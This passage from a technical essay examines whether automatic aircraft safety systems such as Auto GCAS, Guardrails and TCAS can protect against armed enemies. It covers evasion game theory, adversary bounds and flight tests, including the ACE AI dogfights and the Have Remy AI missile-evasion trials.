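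Isaacs reduced the problem to a ship on a line that must step left or right at each tick, and a bomb that takes two ticks to land. When the bomb lands, the ship can only be two steps to the left, two steps to the right, or back where it started. If each step is decided by a fair coin toss, the bomber can aim at the starting point and hit half the time. The ship's best policy is to keep going in the same direction with probability 0.618 and turn round with probability 0.382. It then ends up two steps ahead with probability 0.382 (0.618 squared), back where it started with probability 0.382, and two steps behind with probability 0.236. The bomber therefore can't hit more than about 38 percent of the time, whenever it drops the bomb and wherever it aims.

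Ferguson, in *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, extended the result to other layouts and delays. On a honeycomb grid, where the ship can choose among three directions at each corner, the hit probability falls to about 17 percent. If the bomb's delay is one tick, the bomber hits half the time. For a delay of three ticks, the exact value was still unknown when Ferguson wrote, and he could show only that it lay between 28.4 and 29.4 percent. Several good mathematicians could not solve even this toy problem exactly once the delay was slightly longer, which is a reason not to count on an exact answer for real aircraft.

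The value of randomness therefore depends on how out of date the opponent's information is. The delay is long for an unguided shell or bomb, but much of the benefit may disappear against a homing missile that measures its target's position many times a second. The same mathematics also helps attackers. *Stochastic Analysis of the Interception of Maneuvering Antisurface Missiles* (Lipman, Shinar and Oshman, 1997) analyzes a missile that flies at a ship or ground target and is programmed to maneuver randomly because it can't detect the approaching interceptor. In this case the incoming weapon is the evader, and the defenders have to work with probabilities.

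For a safety engineer, this replaces a guarantee with a probability. A 38 percent chance of being hit may be the best result available, but it is a strange thing to certify. Testing is also harder, because one success no longer predicts the next. Distinguishing a true hit rate of 38 percent from one of 45 percent takes roughly 200 trials, and the result applies only to the enemy tactics that the testers tried. Engineers would also have to verify every maneuver in the repertoire and make sure that the software never picks one that flies the aircraft into a hill.

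Randomness also conflicts with acting late. Under the "last man standing" rule used for drones and transports, the system waits until only one escape path remains, and an enemy with a decent model of the aircraft can work out which path that will be. To keep two or more good options open, the system has to intervene earlier, when a pilot might still have managed alone, which conflicts with the requirement not to interfere. Pilots may also dislike random escapes. Hobbs and colleagues name dependability and predictability as the main basis of trust in automation, and a random escape is deliberately unpredictable.

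### Nowhere to finish

A terrain recovery ends in a terminal safe condition, the climb away from the ground, and the formal methods need a similar condition as a starting point. Singletary and colleagues, for example, assume that engineers can supply a small backup safe set, then use simulation to enlarge it. Level flight at a sensible altitude is enough when the limits are fixed, but it is hard to name any condition that would be safe with an armed enemy nearby.

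Climbing still protects the aircraft from the ground, but it may lift the aircraft from behind a ridge into view of a radar. Leaving the area takes it away from one launcher, but perhaps towards another, and the aircraft that stay behind lose its support. If the backup controller also controls weapons, holding fire avoids the risk of killing bystanders or friendly forces but leaves the attacker free to shoot again. Firing may remove the attacker, but it can also reveal the aircraft's position, hit the wrong target or start a fight that might not have happened. Each of these actions might be right in some situations, but none puts the aircraft in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.

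*A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system* (Shinar, Siegel and Gold, 1989) gives an example of how an aircraft can evade a missile and still lose a winning position. Two armed aircraft, Blue and Red, each try to bring the other into a no-escape zone, where a missile can't miss. Blue is in a position from which the theory guarantees it a win. Red can't get Blue into its no-escape zone, but it can fire from longer range, where a hit is possible if Blue does nothing. Blue has to evade and survives, but while evading it may lose its chance to shoot, and Red may get away.

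A backup controller in Blue's cockpit would have worked perfectly, but it would also have let Red end Blue's attack with one missile that was never likely to hit. If Red knew the monitor's threshold, it could fire just close enough to trigger the recovery, and do so again when Blue came back. An enemy, unlike terrain, can therefore trigger the monitor on purpose.

An aircraft evading a missile must still avoid the ground, and the best turn away from the missile may lead into a valley wall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a system guarding against terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones may predict violations of several limits at once, and they describe the design of multiple recoveries as an open research area. A combined monitor has to find an escape that satisfies every limit, and in some states the aircraft will be able to avoid either danger alone but not both.

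### What carries over

Some of what Auto GCAS does still applies in combat. The terrain still matches the map, and an aircraft evading a missile needs protection from it at least as much as one on a training flight. The aircraft's limits on speed, g and angle of attack also stay the same under fire. A backup system can keep enforcing these limits and preventing ground collisions with methods that already work, whether a person or a computer is flying.

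A stronger argument is that even an intelligent enemy has physical limits. Its missile has a maximum acceleration and a limited supply of fuel, which cunning can't increase. Guarantees in reachability theory use only such limits. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) states that from a safe state, the first player has a way to stay out of danger irrespective of what the second player does. The calculation doesn't require knowledge of the enemy's plans, skill or training, because it already allows for the worst thing the enemy could do within its limits.

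This also makes terrain and missiles look less different in kind. Bansal and colleagues note that engineers use the same two-player mathematics for disturbances such as wind. Wind doesn't react to the pilot, but the calculation assumes the worst possible gust for each maneuver, as if an opponent had chosen it. On this view, an engineer who allows for gusts has already set an adversary bound, an assumed limit on what the other side can do. The same logic applies to protecting an aircraft from a missile, but with a larger bound, perhaps much larger.

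Planning for the worst case does not have to produce constant alarms. Mitchell and colleagues applied their method to air traffic control, treating each aircraft in a pair as though it might be trying to hit the other. They tested it on about 1,600 examples using recorded data from the centre that controls high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. That is an impressive record for such a pessimistic assumption, although airliners turn gently and normally keep five nautical miles apart. The result is little guide to how the method would perform in a dogfight, where pilots fly close together on purpose.

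Computation is a more practical obstacle. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three variables interactively, and those with four or five slowly. Bernhard put the practical limit at three or four, except for one special class of games. If an aircraft and a missile have six variables each, the combined system has twelve, and describing one relative to the other removes only a few. A grid with a hundred values for each of nine variables would have a billion billion points. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split large problems into smaller ones, and computers have become far faster, but Singletary and colleagues still treated the number of variables as a barrier in 2026.

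Engineers can avoid much of this by fixing one recovery, or a handful, and checking each against everything the enemy could do within the bound, rather than searching for the best strategy. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general approach for uncertain systems, in which the software calculates a region containing all possible paths instead of predicting a single one. If the aircraft's recovery stays clear of that region, the result holds even against an enemy who knows the maneuver in advance. The method will reject some states from which a cleverer escape would have worked, but that seems a fair tradeoff for a test that a flight computer can run and an engineer can check. It is probably the most faithful way to apply the Auto GCAS idea against an armed enemy.

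### Who can vouch for the bound

The whole argument depends on the bound, so someone has to be able to defend it. A missile's size limits how much propellant it can carry and therefore how much speed it can gain, and an analyst can roughly estimate both from a good photograph. Bounds on how many missiles the enemy will fire, or where the launchers are, are much harder to defend because physics is almost no help. The number of missiles matters because a calculation that is sound for one may be worthless for two.

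Past behaviour is an unreliable basis for the bound because an opponent can choose to act differently. Even if no enemy aircraft has ever come closer than some distance, or no crew has fired more than two missiles at one target, a designer who builds those habits into the bound is relying on choices the enemy can revise. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in a RAND brief on attacks against air defences and other fleeting targets, use game theory because how well an attack works often depends on how the enemy chooses to respond. A backup system that changes the odds gives the enemy a reason to change its habits.

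Setting a very generous bound on the enemy's capability doesn't solve the problem. In the one-dimensional example, if the pursuer is assumed to sustain 6 g indefinitely, no distance is enough. The monitor would then reject every approach at that closing speed, so it would either take over constantly or be switched off. Overrating the enemy's missiles would also help an enemy who wanted to keep aircraft away. A useful bound must be high enough to cover what the enemy can really do and low enough for the mission to tolerate, and there may be no such bound.

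If the bound on the pursuer's acceleration is too low, the guarantee fails without warning. Suppose the monitor is set for 2.5 g and starts the escape at 816 meters, as designed, but the pursuer can accelerate at 4 g. The pursuer reaches the aircraft 4.6 seconds later, still closing at 155 meters per second. No component has failed, and an integrity check like the one that protects Auto GCAS from a bad navigation unit would have found nothing wrong. The software might detect the extra acceleration during those seconds and raise its estimate, but by then the escape requires more than 2,000 meters, which is more than the aircraft has left.

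Years of uneventful encounters would not have exposed the error either. A map that is wrong about a hill is wrong on every flight, so a survey or a near miss eventually reveals the mistake. But an enemy whose missile can pull 4 g can limit it to 2.5 g in every test that others might observe, and use the full 4 g only when it needs to.

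## Flight tests against terrain and fixed limits

The developers of Auto GCAS used flight tests to settle the seemingly subjective question of how late an automatic recovery has to come before pilots stop objecting to it. They relied on the fact that terrain has no hidden capabilities, whereas a missile crew can conceal what it can do during a test.

### The 1995 pilot study

Earlier warning systems had failed largely because pilots learned to ignore them. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified only one criterion for separating valid warnings from nuisances, and that criterion probably came from a 1995 flight study.

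The pilots in that study dived at the ground at many combinations of dive angle, bank angle, speed and g, and triggered a recovery when they did not want to go any lower. Hobbs and colleagues report that the pilots then rated the timing of the recovery, their own anxiety, and the maneuver's precision and aggressiveness. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the anxiety rating showed whether a pilot had triggered the recovery earlier or later than intended. The developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds of time available, which is the time left before a recovery would come too late.

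Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because the height at which a pilot must start a recovery depends on the dive angle. In a simplified example, an aircraft flying at 200 meters per second pulls out of a dive along a circular arc with a net acceleration of 4 g. The arc has a radius of about 1,020 meters, and from a dive at angle γ the aircraft loses 1,020 × (1 − cos γ) meters before it levels off. That is 137 meters from a 30-degree dive and 510 meters from a 60-degree dive. With 1.5 seconds to spare, the pilot would start the recovery at 287 meters in the shallower dive and at 770 meters in the steeper one.

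Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Taken literally, that would be too late in the 60-degree dive, where the pull-up has to begin 2.9 seconds before the aircraft would hit. Burns presumably meant time available, which is the time left before a pull-up could no longer avoid the ground. The team designed the finished system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of that time left, so an alert pilot would normally have pulled up about a second earlier.

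Lyons and colleagues found that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it uses a large part of the aircraft's maneuvering ability and comes neither too early nor too late. The first condition already accounts for how well each aircraft can maneuver, so the timing can be the same for all aircraft and is approximated by a single equation. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines these conditions mathematically. The recovery must use the largest command allowed, and its lowest point must lie exactly on the edge of a keep-out zone above the ground.

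Lyons and colleagues do not report how much individual pilots differed, so some may have disagreed with the 1.5-second figure. The figure also came from pilots who were alert and expecting to recover. But later interviews by the same researchers support it. The main reason 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base gave for trusting Auto GCAS was that it avoided false alarms.

### A threshold for an enemy

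The study worked because engineers could calculate how much time the pilot had left in every dive and compare it with what the pilot felt. For a missile, that calculation depends on what the missile can do. In the earlier example, a pursuer closes along a line at 200 meters per second. An aircraft 900 meters away still has a little time to spare if the pursuer can accelerate at 2.5 g, but it is already far too late if the pursuer can accelerate at 4 g. Two pilots given different intelligence about the missile could reasonably break away at very different moments.

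Pilots also add a safety margin for uncertainty. Lyons and colleagues mention turbulence, poor visibility and rapid changes in the aircraft's attitude. Little is uncertain when a pilot dives a familiar jet at a known hillside, which is probably why a short threshold was enough. Against an enemy, uncertainty would account for most of the margin, which would change with the radar picture, the latest intelligence and the value of the mission. A pilot might stay within reach of a missile to protect soldiers on the ground, but would rarely gain anything by waiting until the last second to pull up above a hillside.

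Researchers could still put pilots in a simulator, tell them exactly what the enemy missile can do, and record when they break away. This might give a usable threshold for the last seconds of an attack by that missile. But researchers would have to know how each new missile performs and measure the threshold again, whereas the terrain figure can be used for different aircraft because only the aircraft's performance changes.

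### Testing close to the ground

Auto GCAS acts at the last moment, so testing it requires a pilot to keep flying at the ground until then. Skoog describes how the Auto GCAS team planned this for its modified F-16. The engineers simulated every run first. The crew then aimed the aircraft at a target such as Warlock Peak, near Edwards, while control room staff counted down and watched for reasons to abort. If they called an abort, the pilot squeezed the gun trigger, which started an automatic recovery on the test aircraft, and also recovered manually.

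The first runs left at least 4 seconds of time available. The team then reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort threshold. The planned flights covered speeds from 200 knots up to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight, with various loads under the wings.

If the team kept to the 1.5-second floor, it never tested these dives at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, when the finished system was meant to act. This gap may not be serious, because a recovery that starts half a second later follows nearly the same path, only lower, and engineers can calculate how much lower. But that calculation relies on the simulation, so the flights were largely meant to find out how far the simulation could be trusted. Skoog's plan included collecting extra data where the simulation was known to be poor.

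### The Navy's Hornets

The US Navy and Marine Corps relied on simulation in a similar way when they tested the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS) on older F/A-18 Hornets. ATAWS adds an automatic recovery to the Hornet's existing warning system. If the pilot does not respond to the warnings, ATAWS levels the wings and pulls up. Like Auto GCAS, it can't move the throttles.

Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes the tests, which two squadrons flew between 2023 and 2025:

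| Purpose | Flights |
|---|---|
| How the system's logic responds to different dives and recoveries | 32 |
| False warnings and recoveries over flat desert and mountains | 16 |
| Full performance, over seven consecutive weeks | 16 |

The 64 flights covered 177 test points, each a planned set of conditions to fly and measure. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) gives the same numbers, but they appear to come from a Navy announcement, so the article adds little independent confirmation.

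A flight test engineer told Briggs that ATAWS met or exceeded its modeled performance, and a Marine pilot said that it flew like the simulator regardless of terrain or flight profile. The team saw only minor anomalies, none of which required a design change. Briggs works in public affairs for the office that runs the program. The results are encouraging, but Briggs gives no figures, so an outsider can't tell how closely the flights matched the predictions.

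Treated as random samples, 177 test points and 16 flights would be too few for any air force to accept a system on statistics alone. If all 177 points had succeeded, they would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above about 1.7 percent. Sixteen flights without a false recovery would rule out, at the same confidence level, only a rate above roughly one flight in six.

Engineers also use the flights to check the simulator. Once they trust it, they can simulate thousands of dives that nobody has flown. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system departs significantly from the model. Agreement between flight and simulation over many different dives is good evidence that ATAWS stays close to its model, at least within the range of conditions the squadrons flew.

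Flight tests can agree with the simulator and still miss some errors. If both use the same terrain map and it omits a ridge, the flight and the simulation will match until a Hornet flies into that ridge. An aircraft that "exceeded" the model's prediction cleared the ground by more than expected, which is safer, but it could have waited longer before recovering. The extra clearance can therefore help prevent crashes but make nuisances more likely, so the squadrons needed separate flights to check for them.

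### Choosing between escape paths

The F-16 and the Hornet each have one automatic recovery maneuver. Project Have ESCAPE tested whether a computer could choose well among several, as a heavy aircraft would need it to. Trombetta and a team from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet owned by Calspan, with the avoidance software running on a laptop. The aircraft maneuvered to avoid simulated terrain, which the software took from a stored map of real mountains.

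A mountain that exists only in the map data is a fair substitute for a real one when testing a map-based system, because the software never senses the ground and gets the same inputs either way. The test can't expose errors in the map, but it is otherwise nearly as informative as flying at real terrain, and a failed recovery harms nobody. A simulated enemy is a weaker substitute, because someone has to decide how it behaves.

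The team tested a version with three escape paths, straight ahead or a level turn to either side, and a version with five, which added climbing turns to the left and right. Both used the "last man standing" rule described earlier, with a safety margin in time. The team recorded which path the software chose, how closely the aircraft followed it and by how much it missed the ground. The team then compared the flights with a mathematically optimal escape, which avoids the terrain with the least use of the controls.

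Trombetta concluded that three paths are enough for an acceptable system if all three include a climb. But the turns in the three-path version were level, so his conclusion seems to rest on the comparison with the optimal escape, not on flights of the exact design he recommends. The small NASA drone is closer to that design because its three paths all climbed.

His recommendations also show where the predictions fell short. He asks for maneuvers that adapt to the aircraft's state at entry, more precise control of the climb angle, and software that keeps checking the terrain during the escape. Because the ground is stationary, this continued checking should be necessary only when the aircraft strays from the path the software checked. A later project, Have MEDUSA, developed the multi-path approach further and tested it in flight, as Gahan (2019) reports in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision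 Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*.

### Pilots against the guardrails

Singletary and colleagues asked pilots to try to defeat their safety software, Guardrails, whereas the pilots in the tests described so far cooperated with the system. Guardrails flew on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight controls, and completed fourteen test points over five flights at Edwards in September 2024.

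Guardrails does not switch abruptly from the pilot to a backup controller. It blends their commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on h, the smallest safety margin along the simulated recovery. When h is zero or more, λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how sharply the software intervenes. If β is 1, the backup supplies about 5 percent of the command at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero. A pilot can therefore fly along a limit for minutes at a time and keep some control, whereas a switch might go back and forth between two controllers.

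The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It took the aircraft away from a boundary and kept it from crossing an altitude limit. For the g limits, the software capped the command.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load went over by fractions of a g |
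| Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside, with a mild up-and-down oscillation |
| A vertical boundary in the air | Flew straight at it, then kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew alongside it |
| Boundary, floor and g limits together | Attacked them repeatedly for 10 minutes | The aircraft stayed above the floor and inside the boundary, again with slight excesses of g |

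Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen as successes. That is fair for the boundary and the altitude limits, but the g limits were met only if a small tolerance is allowed. They attribute the excess to their model of how the aircraft responds to a command, which was simpler than the real response, and suggest adding a margin or improving the model. The oscillation occurred because the team chose to leave the pilot some authority near the limit, although the software could have taken more control there. The team also found that Guardrails began to act rather far from the altitude floor, which might count as a nuisance in service.

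Singletary and colleagues accurately call the pilots' inputs adversarial, but those inputs came through the controller that Guardrails supervises. Runtime assurance is designed to handle such inputs, and the software can reduce their effect to nothing. When the pilot rolled towards the boundary for those 25 seconds, λ was close to 1 and the stick had almost no effect.

The software has no equivalent of λ for an enemy. It can't reduce a missile's turn, because the missile's commands do not pass through it. The limits in these tests were also fixed, including the 18,700-foot floor. The flights are strong evidence that a runtime assurance system can contain a determined pilot, and presumably badly behaved software in the pilot's place. They did not test a limit that moves in response to the aircraft, which would need a different kind of trial.

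### Between the test points

No test program can fly every dive, so engineers estimate the results of untested dives from those flown. They can do this against a passive hazard because a small change in the conditions usually produces a small change in the result. In the simplified dive used earlier, the aircraft loses 137 meters from 30 degrees and 238 meters from 40 degrees. Averaging the two predicts a loss of about 187 meters from 35 degrees, and the formula gives 184. Two test points thus predict the dives between them to within about 3 meters, and a modest buffer covers the difference.

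If there is a reliable limit on how quickly the result can change between test points, a finite set of flights can support a claim about a range of conditions. This is a much stronger claim than the 1.7 percent from the statistics, and it is the main reason a few dozen flights can be enough. It does not extend beyond the range tested, so dives at 30 and 40 degrees are weak evidence about an inverted dive at 80.

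The assumption of smooth change also fails wherever the software makes a choice. When an aircraft heads straight at a peak, a slight change in heading can make a multi-path system turn left instead of right. An inverted aircraft may roll upright in either direction, and a protection mode may switch off at a particular speed. Testers have to find these points and fly on both sides of them, which is possible because engineers can read the choices in the software.

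Pilots can change how they fly in response to Auto GCAS, even though the terrain stays the same. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, and that they could use the chevrons on the display to judge how much closer to the ground they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If they don't, the test points may no longer represent flying in service, although the aircraft will respond to any particular dive in the same way.

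An enemy can change how it responds. The dives at 30 and 40 degrees are evidence about a dive at 35 because the same physics governs all three. Suppose testers instead watched a missile crew fire at aircraft 10 and 12 kilometers away, one missile each time. They could calculate the flight of a single missile fired from 11 kilometers quite well, but they could not rule out that the crew would save a second missile until the aircraft had finished its first turn.

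## Tests with moving aircraft and simulated enemies

The mildest moving hazard is another aircraft whose pilot also wants to avoid a collision. Airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for decades to protect against it. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and closing speed, then divides distance by speed to estimate the time left before a collision. Two airliners 8 kilometers apart and closing at 400 meters per second have 20 seconds. When the time gets too short, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

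### Aircraft that avoid each other

For those 20 seconds, TCAS can treat the other aircraft's path as roughly a straight line, because airliners rarely maneuver sharply and have no reason to start at the last moment. The main remaining danger is that both crews dodge the same way, so the two systems use a data link to coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. At 1,500 feet per minute, a typical rate for this maneuver, an aircraft climbs or descends 500 feet in 20 seconds. If both start at the same height, they end up 1,000 feet apart vertically if they maneuver in opposite directions, 500 feet apart if only one maneuvers, and still at the same height if both climb.

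The arrangement fails if one side doesn't do its part. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner followed an air traffic controller's order to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. A cargo jet on a converging path was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, although neither the crews nor the controller meant any harm.

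Testers can also learn a lot about this hazard by watching ordinary traffic. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review, explains that flight tests during development cover only a few encounters, on paths that keep the aircraft safely apart. ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, had two major tests of this kind. Once a system is mature, airline pilots fly with it for a long period in unscripted traffic, mainly to check that its alerts are acceptable. This flying is a fair sample of later service because other airline pilots don't change how they fly to defeat the system.

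### Nine escapes instead of one

Fighters train so close together that a collision warning 20 seconds ahead would sound constantly. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) therefore acts only at the last moment, as Auto GCAS does, and flies the escape itself. F-16 Auto GCAS can use a single maneuver because climbing always takes the aircraft away from the ground. Another aircraft may be above, below or to either side, and it will have moved by the time an escape takes effect, so Auto ACAS checks nine maneuvers.

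Two jets with nine maneuvers each have 81 possible pairs. They need only one pair that keeps them apart, so having more maneuvers makes the encounter easier to resolve. They can find that pair because they share their intended escapes over a data link. An enemy with as many maneuvers doesn't share its choice, so the aircraft needs an escape that works against all of them, which gets harder as the enemy's options increase.

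Much less has been published about Auto ACAS than about Auto GCAS. In 2016 the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS was working on a system to integrate the two, according to *Fruits of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In its coverage of later AI dogfights, the magazine paraphrased an Air Force officer as describing F-16 software that avoids both air and ground collisions, but this passing remark is weak evidence that Auto ACAS had reached the fleet.

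Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, simulated 15 F-16s flying across a circle at the same time, controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. With the networks in direct control, two aircraft collided. The researchers then added a module that always held a sequence of commands it had already checked, and replaced it only with another sequence that passed the same check. With the module, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

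Here even the backup controller can be unverified, because the module checks each plan before adopting it. But every stored plan has to end in a permanently safe state. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect, which is safe only if every aircraft stays on its own circle.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, let the other aircraft move independently. Their software alters the pilot's or autopilot's commands as little as possible while keeping a margin h, related to the distance from the other aircraft, from shrinking too fast:

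rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that falls to zero as h does. If h is in meters and α(h) is 0.2h per second, the aircraft may close at up to 200 meters per second when the margin h is 1,000 meters, at up to 50 when it is 250 meters, and not at all when it is zero. A command changes the aircraft's velocity before its position, so the working version uses an extended margin that also accounts for how fast h is changing.

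The rate of change depends on the motion of both aircraft, but the software can alter only its own aircraft's motion. If the other aircraft turns in, the software must command a harder escape to compensate, and the proof puts no limit on how hard that escape can be. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that capping the commands at what a real aircraft can do would lose the formal guarantee, so they tuned the software to keep the commands reasonable in their simulations. These included a model of the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Guardrails flew, with a neural network as the primary controller. Tuning may be enough for traffic that behaves normally, but an attacker would look for situations that require a harder escape than the aircraft can fly.

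Test planners can avoid that problem by agreeing on limits with the other pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) derives safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman into formation behind a lead aircraft. The system has to keep the flight safe for "reasonable lead aircraft dynamics", meaning the lead's speed, turn rate and altitude. This assumption limits the lead's behavior in the same way that an adversary bound limits an enemy's, but the lead pilot is cooperating, so the planners can make it true by telling the pilot what not to do.

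### An AI pilot against a crewed F-16

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which tested AI agents in air combat against opponents, at first only simulated ones. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards flew the X-62A for the program. Over 12 flights in December 2022, ACE's agents fought close-range dogfights against simulated opponents that were also AI agents, while agents from a separate Air Force program fought a simulated adversary at long range (The Aviationist, 2026). According to DARPA (2023), the flights produced no major problems, but the results differed somewhat from the simulations.

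In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. According to a Test Pilot School officer quoted in The Washington Times (2024), the team built up to this by starting the AI in defensive positions, then moving it to offensive ones, and finally having it meet the other jet nose to nose.

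Several mechanisms were at work in these fights, and they had different jobs:

| Part | What it did | What it guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Combat software | Maneuvered to win the dogfight | Losing |
| Rules learned in training | Kept the AI within flight limits, away from the ground and other aircraft, and within rules on when it may fire | Crashes, collisions and improper shots |
| Safety trips | Disengaged the AI, steadied the jet and handed it to a safety pilot | Leaving the safe range of flight conditions |
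| Safety pilots | Could disengage the AI at any time | Dangers they noticed themselves |

According to a Defense Department summary quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained the AI to comply with the rules and tested its compliance "in advance of formal verification methods". The team had therefore tested compliance but not formally proved it. The Washington Times notes that an earlier AI, which beat a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, had not learned such rules at all.

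The safety trips come closest to the runtime assurance in Auto GCAS. The Air Current reports that they date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. The school left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said they protect the aircraft so well that the school rated every AI flight as low risk, no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16. The Washington Times reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Few organisations would let a jet fly with that much new code each time without an older, independent mechanism to protect it, so ACE is good evidence that runtime assurance makes such rapid changes practical.

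None of the protective mechanisms was meant to keep the aircraft out of the opponent's line of fire. The firing rules appear to concern the AI's own shots. Avoiding the opponent's shots was part of winning, so the combat software handled it, although that software had the least assurance of any part of the system.

This division has a practical reason. Two jets that meet nose to nose may each come within reach of the other's weapons, and a monitor that forbade this would turn the aircraft away before the fight began. A minimum distance between the jets doesn't cause this problem because both sides have reason to keep it. The human pilot was trying to beat the AI but didn't want to hit it, so the two cooperated to avoid collisions, much as airliners do.

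Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about collisions and flight limits in a demanding setting. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the program manager declined to say who won because the outcome was classified. The public evidence therefore covers dangers that both pilots wanted to avoid, such as collisions, but not how well the AI defended itself against the opponent's simulated attacks.

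### Have Remy

Have Remy is the most direct attempt to apply the idea behind Auto GCAS to avoiding surface-to-air missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School worked on it with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, and named it after the rat in *Ratatouille* who steers a human chef. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares its purpose with that of Auto GCAS, and Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* calls it a more advanced extension of the same logic. Development ran through 2025, with live flights that fall, and Lockheed Martin announced the flights on 23 February 2026.

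The fullest account is in Aerospace America, which interviewed two of the Air Force participants, James Wang and Young Wu. Lockheed Martin first built dozens of AI agents and trained them in simplified simulations of missile attacks. The simulations varied at random so that an agent had to adapt and could not memorize one situation. Wang hoped that real flight would fall within the range of variations the agents had practiced. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions.

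The best agents moved on to more detailed simulations, and students watched the maneuvers in an F-16 simulator before experiencing them in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights. The crew loaded the agents onto a tablet connected to the X-62A, took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario, and pressed "go". The agent flew the jet in response to a simulated missile until the jet dodged it, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and set up another run or landed.

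The agent chose its movements as the attack developed instead of following a fixed recovery. Wu said that it mostly did what pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Sometimes it did something a fighter pilot would not recognize as missile evasion. To go left, a pilot would bank left and pull, but Wang recalled an agent that banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats as the jet swung through a wide outside turn into a dive.

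Autonomy Global reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, the limit for the aircraft in these tests, and stayed above a minimum speed. A fully capable F-16 can pull 9 g, so harder escape maneuvers might be possible in combat. The flights covered more than 100 test points, and engineers changed the software between flights, sometimes overnight.

This approach makes sense because a single published maneuver is the part of Auto GCAS that an enemy could most easily exploit, and Have Remy replaced it with a response that depends on the attack. With random variation in training, the designers also don't have to know the missile's exact performance, only a range that includes it. Lockheed Martin says the students helped assess monitoring algorithms that compare how an agent flies with how it behaved in simulation. Such a monitor could warn that the agent is in unfamiliar conditions, as integrity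 checks do for Auto GCAS.

An agent that evades missiles may also not need to be perfect. Auto GCAS has to be nearly faultless because an alert pilot would usually pull up without it. A pilot with a missile a few seconds away may be confused, overloaded or unconscious. Even without a guarantee, an agent would save lives if it escaped more often than that pilot. OJ Sanchez, then head of Skunk Works, told Defense One (*Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, 2026) that he could think of no more stressful place for a human than a fighter cockpit under attack.

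No public results show whether the agents do escape more often. Defense One reports a successful evasion, but neither Lockheed Martin nor the participants said what share of missiles the agents dodged or how they compared with human pilots. Wang, Wu and a Lockheed Martin manager told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether agents trained in simulation would fly a real jet as expected, and all three said the agents did. They said the goal was not to dodge every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios.

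Even a perfect score would have been hard to interpret. If five agents shared 100 test points equally, each flew 20. An agent that escaped all 20 times could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some of the agents may also have changed between flights.

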